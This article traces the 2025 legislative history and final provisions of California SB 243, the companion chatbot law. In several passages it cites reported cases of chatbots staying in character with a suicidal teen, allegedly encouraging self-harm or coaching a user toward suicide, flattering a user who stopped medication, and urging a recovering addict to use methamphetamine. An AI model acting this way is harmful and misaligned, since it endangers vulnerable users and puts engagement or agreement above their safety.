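# California SB 243, the companion chatbot law of October 2025

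## How the bill began and who took sides, January to August 2025

SB 243 is a California statute on companion chatbots, AI systems that can act as a user's friend or partner. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed a second Padilla bill, Adam's Law (SB 1119), which replaces SB 243's duties toward users a company knows are minors.

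### What a companion chatbot is

People talk to companion chatbots for company. Character.AI lets them chat by text or voice with characters that other users have built, some of which imitate celebrities, parents or therapists. Replika users choose what kind of relationship to have, and pay for some kinds, such as partner or spouse. By mid-2025 Character.AI had more than 20 million users, who spent an average of around two hours a day on it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 243* (2025). The committee's staff took both figures from a statistics website, not the company.

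From March 28, 2025, the bill defined a companion chatbot by what a system can do. It covered any AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet "a user's social needs", "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (human-like traits) and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The word "including" makes it somewhat unclear whether a system must have both traits or whether they are only examples. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* treats them as requirements. It also finds the definition slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law, because California's does not mention remembering a user's history or starting conversations unprompted.

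The duties apply to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. Until September 2025, the bill excluded only bots used solely for customer service.

### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot, to which he had confided suicidal thoughts. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company for wrongful death in federal court in Orlando. Padilla cited the case when he introduced the bill, and the committee analyses mention it repeatedly.

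Garcia joined Padilla at a press conference in Sacramento on July 8, 2025, the day of the bill's first Assembly hearing. She said that the chatbot had never referred her son to a suicide crisis hotline and that it "never broke character" to tell him it was an AI, according to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025). The bill addresses both complaints, with one clause on crisis referrals and another on reminders that the chatbot is not human. The conversation printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), fits Garcia's account. The chatbot pleads with the boy not to hurt himself, but it stays in character and offers no outside help.

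The committees also relied on two other cases. In one, the family of a 17-year-old in Texas sued, alleging that Character.AI chatbots had encouraged self-harm and hostility to his parents. In the other, a Belgian man died by suicide in 2023 after long exchanges with a chatbot called Eliza. All of this came from lawsuits and press reports, which gave lawmakers a pattern to respond to but no measure of how common such harm is.

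### From a bill about children to a bill about everyone

Padilla introduced SB 243 on January 30, 2025, as a bill mainly about minors. The versions on CalMatters' page *SB 243* (2025) show how much the text changed before the Assembly took it up.

| Subject | January 30 text | July 3 text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | User-created characters with an apparent personality | AI systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, except customer-service bots |
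| Unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both, for minors | The same, for all users |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Periodic, for all users | At the start of every interaction and at least every three hours, for all users |
| Crisis protocol | None | A condition of operating at all; must include referral to a crisis line; details go on the operator's website |
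| Annual report | Suicidal ideation, attempts and deaths among minors; times a chatbot raised the subject | Suicidal ideation detected in any user; times a chatbot raised the subject |
| Audits | Regular, by a third party | Regular, by an independent third party, with a free public summary |
| Warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | To minors and their parents | To all users |
| Private right of action | None | Court orders, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation |

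Most of the changes to the bill came within four days. Amendments of March 24 added the crisis protocol and the right to sue, and dropped the counts of suicide attempts and deaths, which operators would seldom have known. On March 28 Padilla replaced the definition and removed the wording that limited provisions to minors. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) records further amendments on April 21, which sent the annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and required the office to post the data online. Senate Judiciary staff had complained that the earlier recipient, the Department of Health Care Services, had no instructions for using the reports. The staff had also suggested that auditors be independent, and the July 3 amendments required this.

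The clause on rewards draws on an old finding in psychology that people keep returning to something that rewards them irregularly. The Privacy Committee's example was a chatbot that sends "I miss you" to a user who has stopped writing. The other half of the clause, on encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", had no such basis. Its literal wording could cover a chatbot that ends its answers with a friendly question.

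Opposition in the legislature was thin throughout.

| Date (2025) | Body | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| April 30 | Senate Health Committee | 8–0 |
| May 23 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| June 3 | Full Senate | 28–5 |
| July 8 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–1 |
| July 15 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| August 29 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–1 |

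LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) gives the June 3 vote as 28–4 in its list of roll calls, but its bill history and the Senate's list of votes by member both show five noes. Both appropriations committees temporarily held the bill on their suspense files, where bills with notable costs await a later decision. The Assembly's fiscal staff thought the Office of Suicide Prevention could absorb the reporting work, but they could not estimate what new lawsuits would cost the courts.

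### The early supporters

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, endorsed the bill on February 3. Common Sense Media (2025) emphasized the annual reports most, expecting them to help the public better understand the scale of the harm. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly argued for safety monitoring. She called SB 243 the first bill of its kind that she knew of in the country, as Symon (2025) reported in *Bill to Limit Youth Chatbot Usage Gains Support In The Senate*.

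Doctors' groups backed the bill next. The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, which represents more than 5,000 pediatric physicians, supported the clause on unpredictable rewards and called chatbots "persuasive agents capable of influencing behavior in powerful ways". The California State Association of Psychiatrists supported the reporting requirement. In its letter, it praised the data on suicidal ideation "among minor users", although the March amendments had removed the limit to minors. By July, supporters also included the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry and several technology advocacy groups, among them the Transparency Coalition and Tech Oversight California.

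The research behind these letters was suggestive at best. StateScoop described a March 2025 MIT Media Lab study in which people who used chatbots more each day also reported more loneliness and dependence. This correlation cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people seek out chatbots, and the Privacy Committee's staff cited other work in which about 12% of users said they had turned to chatbots because they were lonely. Supporters could fairly answer that the annual counts were meant to provide the missing evidence. That argument is weaker as a defense of the engagement clause, which would have restricted products before the data came in.

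Gus Stevenson, an early critic who advises technology companies on young users, told Symon that children would click a box saying they were 18 and dismiss any reminder. Stevenson thought a permanent label in the chat window would work better. Part of this criticism did not apply to the January text, which had no age check and whose reminder covered all users. But the concern about children misstating their age applies to any duty that depends on knowing who is a minor.

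In July, Common Sense Media still supported SB 243 but was also sponsoring AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that Newsom later vetoed. In a July 16 statement, it said AB 1064 would ban AI companions for minors and described SB 243 as guardrails for users of all ages (Common Sense Media, 2025).

### The industry's objections

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, led the opposition together with the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Civil Justice Association of California. TechNet's regional executive director, Robert Boykin, told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that "we completely agree with the intent of the bill", according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025). The coalition objected to the bill's scope, writing that general-purpose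 models were "still included in this definition" although they were much less likely to confuse people about whether they were talking to a machine.

TechNet was right about the text. The January definition, which referred to user-created characters, would have fitted Character.AI closely but ChatGPT poorly, while the March definition fitted both. The staff of the Privacy Committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, did not deny this. They replied that covering systems like ChatGPT and Gemini was "essential", because the bill was about harmful emotional attachment and people also form such attachments to general-purpose chatbots. They cited a *New York Times* profile of a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT. They also raised the problem of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree, noting that OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model four days after release because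 the model had become too flattering, and that one user had reported that it praised a decision to stop taking medication. The staff also cited an experiment in which a chatbot that researchers had optimized for user feedback urged a fictional man trying to quit methamphetamine to take some.

These examples show that a general-purpose chatbot can do this kind of harm. A graver case emerged in late August, when the *New York Times* reported on a suicidal teenager in Southern California who had confided in ChatGPT. The Assembly's floor analysis added his death to its list of cases. In a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users that the Privacy Committee cited, only a small subset used it as a companion, though they reported more loneliness and less contact with other people. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted an *MIT Technology Review* article on an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs, which found that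 sexual role-play was the second most popular use. On either finding, the committee's argument is strong for the crisis protocol, which matters only when someone is in danger, but much weaker for the repeated notices, which everyone would have seen, even people asking for help with a spreadsheet.

The coalition also called the terms vague. It questioned whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview would be meeting "social needs", and whether one that remembers earlier questions would be sustaining a relationship. Staff answered the first question with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which social needs are those for belonging, usually met by friends, partners and family. They wrote that a mock interview would not typically amount to such a relationship, and that memory across conversations is how real relationships develop. The interview answer settles the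 matter for a program that only conducts interviews. It does not help the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, because the definition depends on what the system is "capable" of, whatever a given user does with it. Staff wrote as though the test were how a chatbot "is designed or used", but the bill did not contain those words.

Some of the arguments in the coalition's letter were weak. The coalition argued that SB 1001, a 2018 California law, already required bots to disclose their identity. But the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), explains that SB 1001 applies only to someone who uses a bot to mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A companion chatbot can foster dependence without doing either. The coalition also warned that disclosures to minors would force companies to verify ages. That would have been a reasonable worry about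 the January text, but by July the bill required the warning for every user, so companies didn't need to check anyone's age.

Cost was harder to judge because neither side offered a figure. The Privacy Committee's staff noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already detected signs of suicidal thinking and directed users to help. The staff assumed that these companies also counted such cases. They conceded that audits might add expense, but defended them as a way to keep companies from "grading their own homework". They did not discuss smaller operators in their reply, and the bill required "regular" audits without specifying how often.

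The sharpest dispute over enforcement concerned the private right of action. TechNet's coalition said it would punish trivial faults, such as a glitch that stopped one three-hour notice from appearing, and asked that only the Attorney General enforce the law. The Judiciary Committee's staff answered that only a person who "suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" could sue, which means the violation must have caused a concrete harm. A user could not sue over a missed notice alone, but might be able to if a chatbot failed to give a crisis referral and the user then had a mental health episode.

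Operators still faced some exposure because the $1,000 was a minimum for each violation. A user who had opened a chatbot on 100 days without seeing the required notice could ask for $100,000 if the missing notices had caused them injury. The staff expected actual damages to exceed the statutory sum in most cases. They did not discuss how violations might add up or compare private suits with enforcement by the Attorney General. Padilla addressed that choice at the July 15 hearing, where he acknowledged that the state's courts were "on the verge of collapse" but said that this harm still needed a remedy of its own.

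### The First Amendment case

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, opposed the bill on different grounds, arguing that three clauses were unconstitutional. It said two of them, the clause on rewards and engagement and the crisis protocol, would face strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a law affecting speech. As the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff explained, a court first asks whether a law is content based, meaning that an official would have to examine what someone said to tell whether the law had been violated. A content-based law is presumptively unconstitutional and survives only if it serves a compelling purpose by the least restrictive means available. A content-neutral law must be narrowly tailored to a significant interest, but need not use the least restrictive means. Courts are more lenient still toward laws that require businesses to disclose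 plain facts.

EFF's appeal to strict scrutiny depends on treating a chatbot's output as protected speech, an assumption that neither judiciary committee's staff questioned.

The clause on rewards and engagement was the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. EFF called it a blanket restriction on speech and doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify one for all users, "especially adults". A court might see the ban on unpredictable rewards as regulating timing and product design more than any message. The ban on "encouraging increased engagement" was harder to defend that way, because someone would have to read what the chatbot said to know whether it had done so. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff summarized the clause as covering "excessive" engagement, a limit the text lacked. Even California's law against addictive social media feeds, which protected only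 minors, was in litigation and subject to an injunction. The March amendments had extended SB 243's clause from minors to everyone, which made it harder to call narrowly tailored.

EFF's objection to the crisis protocol was more modest. The group accepted that the government probably has a compelling interest in preventing suicide, but complained that the clause did not tell operators what would satisfy it. The bill named one element, a referral to a hotline or text line, after the words "including, but not limited to". The Privacy Committee's own analysis supports EFF's complaint, because its staff wrote that the protocol must include "immediate interruption of the interaction", which appears nowhere in the clause. If the legislature's staff could read a missing duty into the clause, an operator could reasonably wonder what a court would read into it. A list of required steps would have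 fixed much of this drafting defect.

The weakest argument was against the suitability warning, which EFF said assumed that all chatbots pose risks to minors. The bill required companies to say only that chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", which is almost undeniable. A company could still object that suitability is a matter of opinion, and that the state should not make it express one about its own product.

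The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff examined two other clauses and did not directly answer any of these three arguments. They expected the notice that a chatbot is not human to survive under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that lets governments require accurate and uncontroversial factual disclosures, although a court might question whether every three hours was too often. The annual counts of suicidal ideation worried them more. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the regional federal appeals court had blocked key parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. SB 243 likewise required companies to identify and count speech on a particular subject. The staff saw real differences, because the bill imposed no speech policy and dealt with suicide risk rather than political opinion, but they did not predict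 that the clause would survive.

Padilla told the committee that "we've tried to tailor that language very narrowly" and offered to keep working on it. The bill still had its July 3 text when it left the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 29.

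## How the bill was narrowed and signed, September and October 2025

The Assembly amended SB 243 on the floor on September 4, 2025, six days after the bill cleared its last committee. Senate staff wrote in their floor analysis that the changes "significantly narrow" the bill's requirements. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports, citing two people who spoke anonymously, that Newsom's office consulted on the amendments. Padilla told Lima-Strong that he had been working "very collaboratively" with the governor's office.

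### What the September amendments changed

The bill versions on CalMatters' page show each change.

| Subject | July 3 text | September 4 text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems excluded | Customer-service bots | Also bots used only for certain business, research or technical tasks; video-game bots that can discuss only the game; smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion |
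| Unpredictable rewards and encouragement of more use | Reasonable steps to prevent both, for all users | Deleted |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start of every interaction and at least every three hours, for all users | Only where a reasonable person would be misled; known minors must always be told |
| Break reminder | None | At least every three hours, for known minors |
| Sexual content | No provision | Reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from showing known minors sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in such conduct |
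| Crisis protocol | Must address suicidal thoughts that users express | Must prevent suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis line |
| Annual report | Suicidal ideation detected; times a chatbot raised the subject | From July 1, 2027: number of crisis referrals, and a description of the operator's protocols |
| Audits | Regular and independent, with a public summary | Deleted |
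| Suitability warning; private right of action | Both included | Both kept |

This round of amendments removed the ban on unpredictable rewards, which had been in the bill since January and was the only clause aimed at the techniques that keep people using a chatbot. The deletion was easy to miss. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection omitted it from their summary of the recent amendments for the floor vote. On September 9, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) still listed a ban on "addictive reward structures" among the bill's contents in *California Wraps Up Legislative Session With AI, Chatbot Measures Under Consideration* (2025), and it did so again in a statement on September 15. Even the Senate's analysis for the final vote reprinted the Electronic Frontier Foundation's argument against the clause. Neither chamber's staff gave a reason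 for the removal, but legal caution is a plausible one, because this clause was the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

The narrower notice partly met TechNet's complaint that users of general-purpose chatbots rarely mistake them for people. But it offers less protection to a user whose judgment slips over time. According to the Assembly's analysis, the Belgian man who died in 2023 came to believe that the chatbot Eliza was a real person. A repeated reminder might have helped someone in his position, but the new test depends only on what a reasonable person would believe.

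Some of the amendments strengthened the bill. The crisis protocol in the July version dealt with what users said, and the September version extended it to what the chatbot produces. This change is relevant to the case of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents allege that ChatGPT coached him toward suicide. In August, Padilla had written to every member of the legislature about Raine's death. The duties on sexual content and breaks were also new, though both apply only to users the operator knows are minors.

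The reports no longer had to include their most useful figure, the number of times a chatbot itself brought up suicide. The count of crisis referrals that replaced it is ambiguous, because a high number could mean that many users are in distress or that the operator is good at noticing them. The old count of detected cases was also ambiguous, but it described users' distress directly. The Privacy Committee's staff described the audits as "replaced" by self-reporting, but the July text had already required both, so the change removed the audits without replacing them.

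In their analysis of the July text, the same staff had quoted TechNet's coalition objecting to the cost of notices, reports and audits. They left that objection out of the September analysis, but kept the coalition's objections to the definition of a companion chatbot and to the private right of action. The industry had won much of what it wanted on compliance but little on liability, because the amendments added exemptions to the definition without changing its core and did not touch the right to sue.

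### The advocates who withdrew

Tech Oversight California, which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, withdrew its support on September 7. Its executive director, Sacha Haworth, gave Padilla four reasons in a letter:

- The protections were weaker. Users would get fewer notices, the duty on sexual content set "the lowest possible bar", and the clauses for children depended on operators knowing a user's age, which Haworth said they could easily ignore.
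- The bill now exempted video games and smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa products.
- It no longer required independent audits.
- Reporting would not begin until July 2027, which Haworth called "an unacceptably long wait".

The point about age is the strongest of these. The July text covered all users, so a company gained nothing by not knowing their ages. Under the September text, an operator that avoids learning users' ages may escape every duty that applies only to users it knows are minors. The complaint about exemptions is weaker, because the law still covers a game character that can discuss self-harm or a smart speaker that sustains a relationship with its owner.

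The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, also withdrew its support in the days before the final votes. In a letter that Lima-Strong obtained, it warned that the bill could "mislead parents and users into believing they are safeguarded when they are not". It wrote that SB 243 risked becoming "an empty gesture" without the audits and other deleted protections. Mothers Against Media Addiction, another advocacy group, dropped its support too and blamed "dirty tricks" by technology groups.

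Haworth went further after the bill passed, calling it "worse than doing nothing", according to KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill*, which cites the *Sacramento Bee*. That is hard to accept on the text alone, because California had no comparable crisis-protocol duty before and the final bill let injured people sue over a breach. The claim holds only if false reassurance, or a weak model for other states to copy, would do more damage than those provisions prevent. Both are reasonable fears, but neither group offered evidence of how large the harm would be.

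Common Sense Media's withdrawal is harder to date exactly. Lima-Strong reported that the group revoked its support by letter just days before final passage, but quoted only from the letters of Tech Oversight and the pediatricians. In the *Los Angeles Times* article *Gov. Newsom signs AI safety bill aimed at protecting children from chatbots*, Wong and Christopher (2025) reported that both Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight objected to "industry-friendly exemptions". The phrase is a heading in Tech Oversight's letter, so it may not be Common Sense Media's own. Common Sense Media's clearest public statement came from its chief executive, Jim Steyer, who told Lima-Strong that "it's very disappointing what happened to 243" and called AB 1064 "the bill that matters".

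The Senate's list of supporters, verified on September 10, had shrunk to three: the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council. Groups missing from the list had not necessarily withdrawn their support. The Transparency Coalition was missing, but its founders thanked Padilla for the bill's passage in a press release from his office. CalMatters' list of positions still shows Common Sense Media and the pediatricians in support, although they had withdrawn it.

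By September 22, Common Sense Media was calling AB 1064 the only bill on Newsom's desk that would protect children from companion chatbots, in *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom's Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). As AB 1064's sponsor, it had an interest in making the choice look that stark. AB 1064 and SB 243 did not conflict. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had each supported the other's bill, and both hoped Newsom would sign both bills.

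### What AB 1064 would have banned

AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, would have barred operators from making a companion chatbot available to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behavior. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) lists six kinds:

1. encouraging self-harm, suicidal ideation, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating;
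2. offering mental health therapy without a qualified professional's direct supervision, or discouraging a child from seeking help;
3. encouraging a child to harm others or break the law;
4. engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
5. putting validation of a child's beliefs or wishes ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety;
6. optimizing for engagement at the expense of the other five safeguards.

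Until 2027 the ban would have applied only where an operator actually knew that a user was a child. After that, an operator would have had to treat users as children unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. This would have closed the gap that Haworth saw in SB 243. By late September, nearly 70 organizations and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had backed AB 1064. The Assembly passed it 60–8 and the Senate passed it 31–6.

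Opponents said AB 1064 would in practice keep minors away from chatbots altogether. Whether it would have done so depends largely on the words "foreseeably capable". SB 243 requires operators to have a protocol or take reasonable measures, while AB 1064 would have restricted chatbots based on what they might do. A company that knows its safeguards sometimes fail can foresee another failure, so it would have had to keep its product from children even if failures were rare. Supporters could answer that the bill was meant to make companies show a product was safe before offering it to children.

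The scope of the ban was also uncertain. Bauer-Kahan had borrowed New York's slightly narrower definition, which covers systems that simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering a user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. In its request for a veto, CCIA (2025) argued that this might cover "effectively all chatbots", because most remember context and will discuss personal subjects if asked. The requirement of unprompted emotional questions should have excluded many of them, but CCIA said that the bill did not define "emotion-based" and that even a bot asking whether a user needed anything might count. The legislature's staff gave the industry some support by writing that the definition included general-purpose chatbots that simulate such relationships, among them the version of ChatGPT that Raine had used.

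The clause on factual accuracy drew the sharpest criticism. CCIA's coalition asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old who wants to know whether Santa is real, or a child who asks whether a sick parent will die. *One Big Beautiful Veto Request* (Lilly, 2025), written for the trade group NetChoice, argued that the clause would have the government decide what is true and would burden religious expression. These objections show a drafting problem in only one item on the list. The legislature could have rewritten that clause and kept the bans on sexual conversations and encouragement of self-harm.

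CCIA's estimate that California could lose between $2.7 billion and $40 billion a year in tax revenue was much less convincing. CCIA assumed that a bill on children's access to chatbots would make the state forgo all of AI's expected contribution to economic output, a boost of 1% to about 15%.

### Where the trade groups stood

On September 10, the Senate still formally listed all five of SB 243's earlier opponents, including CCIA and TechNet, as opposed to the bill. In public, however, some of the industry had already softened its opposition.

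CCIA changed its position more than any other listed opponent. Lecher's *Regulate AI chatbots* reports that it testified against the bill earlier in the year and shifted its position after the last-minute changes. On September 9, the day before the Senate verified its list, CCIA's state policy manager, Aodhan Downey, said SB 243 would provide "a safer environment for children" without an overbroad ban on AI products. On September 19, CCIA requested a veto of AB 1064 only. LAist's *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health*, a republished CalMatters report, described the group as "ending up supporting" SB 243. That goes a little beyond Downey's statement, which praised the bill but didn't ask anyone to vote for it or sign it.

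The Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, had come to support the bill earlier. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable" in an op-ed that the Times of San Diego (2025) published on August 27. The bill then still contained the audits and the ban on unpredictable rewards, so the September cuts cannot explain this endorsement. The op-ed attacked AB 1064 and presented SB 243 as the better alternative.

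Other groups still objected to SB 243. Robert Boykin of TechNet conceded that it "establishes clearer rules" but had concerns about its approach. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, asked Newsom to veto both bills, arguing that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that small companies could not easily absorb. CCIA told the Daily Journal that it believed TechNet would also request a veto of SB 243, but TechNet did not respond to the newspaper (*Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills*, 2025). NetChoice asked Newsom to veto five bills, including AB 1064 but not SB 243.

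State filings give a partial picture of the money involved. Lima-Strong's review covers lobbying in the first half of 2025.

| Group | Lobbying, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Nearly $200,000 |
| Common Sense Media | Over $94,000 |
| CCIA | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 |

Each industry group in the table lobbied on both chatbot bills and on many others, so the totals do not show how much any of them spent on SB 243. Their advertising was easier to trace. The American Innovators Network spent more than $50,000 in three months on over 90 online ads about California politics, more than two dozen of which attacked AB 1064. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against the same bill. Most of the industry clearly saw AB 1064 as the greater threat, which made SB 243 look better by comparison.

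### The final votes and Padilla's defense

The Assembly passed the amended bill 59–1 on September 10, with 20 members not voting. Carl DeMaio, a Republican, cast the only vote against it. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 33–3 the next day, a wider margin than its 28–5 vote in June.

Padilla defended the final text as the version that could become law. He told Lima-Strong that he would have liked the strongest possible protections, but that the legislature has to pass a bill and the governor has to sign it "in order to have any protections at all". He also wanted rules that could be in place by January 2026. On the Senate floor, he said the bill's safeguards would become "the bedrock for further regulation".

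Padilla probably did not need such deep cuts to get SB 243 through the legislature, where no committee had cast more than one vote against it. The case for the cuts is stronger with Governor Newsom, whose signature was less certain. He had vetoed SB 1047, a broad AI safety bill, in 2024, and his office had consulted on the September amendments. His later veto of AB 1064 made Padilla's caution look more reasonable, although it can't show whether Newsom would have rejected a version of SB 243 with audits.

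### The signature and the veto

Newsom signed SB 243 on October 13 and announced it with other technology bills in *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). He cited "truly horrific and tragic examples" of young people harmed by technology and said that companies could not continue "without necessary limits and accountability". Another of the bills, AB 1043, requires operating systems and app stores to provide signals of a user's age, which may eventually make it harder for chatbot operators to remain unaware that a user is a minor.

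Megan Garcia, who had testified for the bill at several hearings, welcomed the signature. In *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, she said that companies finally had a legal duty to protect people who tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts. She also said that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing such content, but this does not guarantee that a chatbot will never produce it.

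Newsom vetoed AB 1064 later the same day. In his veto message, which the legislature's analysis reprints, he wrote that he strongly supported the bill's goal but that its restrictions were so broad they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that adolescents need to learn how AI works and how to judge its answers, which they cannot do if the state keeps the tools from them. He pointed to SB 243 as the protection already in place and promised to work with the legislature on a further bill in 2026.

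The argument about education has force if AB 1064 would have covered general-purpose chatbots, as the legislature's staff thought it could, but it has little bearing on products built to act as a teenager's romantic partner. Newsom did not say which of the six prohibitions went too far or how he would have changed them, and his office did not respond when Axios requested comment for *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). His message also said SB 243 required operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for minors. The law requires only reasonable measures, covers images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct rather than all explicit text, and applies only to users known to be minors. His overstatement gives some weight to the pediatricians' warning that people would think the bill was stronger than it was.

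*Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reported that Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed" that Newsom had sided with "Big Tech", while TechNet thanked him for vetoing AB 1064. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media called the veto "deeply disappointing" and blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". The trade groups disclosed about $500,000 in spending for the first half of the year, but that figure excludes the busiest months and any lobbying by individual companies such as Meta, which also opposed the bill. Steyer did not name SB 243, but he welcomed the "landmark online protections" for children that Newsom had just signed and credited parents, teenagers and other advocates for them. He said Common Sense Media would start revising AB 1064 that autumn and try to pass it quickly in 2026.

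## What the signed law required

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, as sections 22601 to 22606 of California's Business and Professions Code. Adam's Law removes the extra duties toward known minors but leaves the rest of the October 2025 text in force. Eichen and Leong's *Adam's Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2027, as the newer law's effective date.

| Duty | Section | Who benefits | When it applies |
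|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | 22602(a) | Every user | From January 1, 2026 |
| Crisis protocol | 22602(b) | Every user | From January 1, 2026 |
| AI disclosure, break reminder and sexual-content measures | 22602(c) | Known minors | During 2026 only |
| Annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention | 22603 | The public, through posted data | From July 1, 2027 |
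| Warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | 22604 | Every user | From January 1, 2026 |

### Which systems and companies it covers

Section 22601 keeps the broad definition from March 2025 and excludes three kinds of system:

1. a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance;
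2. a video-game bot that can reply only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct or keep up a conversation on anything else;
3. a stand-alone speaker with a voice assistant, if it does not sustain a relationship across conversations or produce responses likely to stir emotion.

According to the law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025), these exclusions apply only if a system cannot engage with emotional or sensitive subjects. The exclusions for games and speakers do have this condition, but the business exclusion does not, so a customer-service bot that is warm and remembers past conversations is exempt if it is used only for customer service. *Client Insight*, from the law firm Gunderson Dettmer, lists customer-service bots that remember earlier conversations or adapt their tone as regulated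 systems. This seems inconsistent with the law's text unless the bot also does something else.

It is harder to tell whether chatbots with mixed uses are exempt. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, written while SB 243 was still a bill, gives the examples of a bank's bot that helps customers manage stress as well as money, and a "study buddy" that supports students emotionally. Neither is clearly "used only for" an exempt purpose. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT is exempt. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of a follow-up bill, again counts it among the systems that can be companion chatbots, but a court could disagree.

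The law sets no minimum size for an operator. A startup that builds a companion app on another company's model is the operator of that app. Gunderson Dettmer advises that the startup cannot delegate its duties to the model's developer.

### Duties toward every user

An operator must give a "clear and conspicuous notification" that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person talking to it would be misled into thinking it human. The clause does not specify the wording or timing of the notice, or explain how to apply the test. Lawyers at Skadden suggest that companies may want to show the notice even if they expect many customers to realize they are talking to a machine, because a wrong guess could bring a lawsuit (Levi, McTigue and Slawe, in *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*). A company that omits the notice has a fair argument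 that no reasonable person would be misled if it openly markets its app as an AI companion. Adults using such apps may therefore have no right to a notice.

The crisis protocol in SB 243 covers users of all ages. Subdivision (b) of section 22602 refers to "users" and mentions no age, while the words "knows is a minor" appear only in subdivision (c). People commonly assume the protocol covers only minors because Newsom and much of the press presented SB 243 as a law to protect children. Legislative staff have sometimes blurred this point too. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) describes knowledge of a user's age as the threshold for "the obligations of the law", although it later separates the two sets of duties correctly.

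SB 243 bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The law does not require the protocol to work every time, so a single harmful reply does not prove a violation. A plaintiff would have a better case against an operator that had no protocol, left out the required crisis referral, or never put its protocol into practice.

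The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis line or similar service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The clause does not expressly require the operator to bring in a human reviewer or alert a parent.

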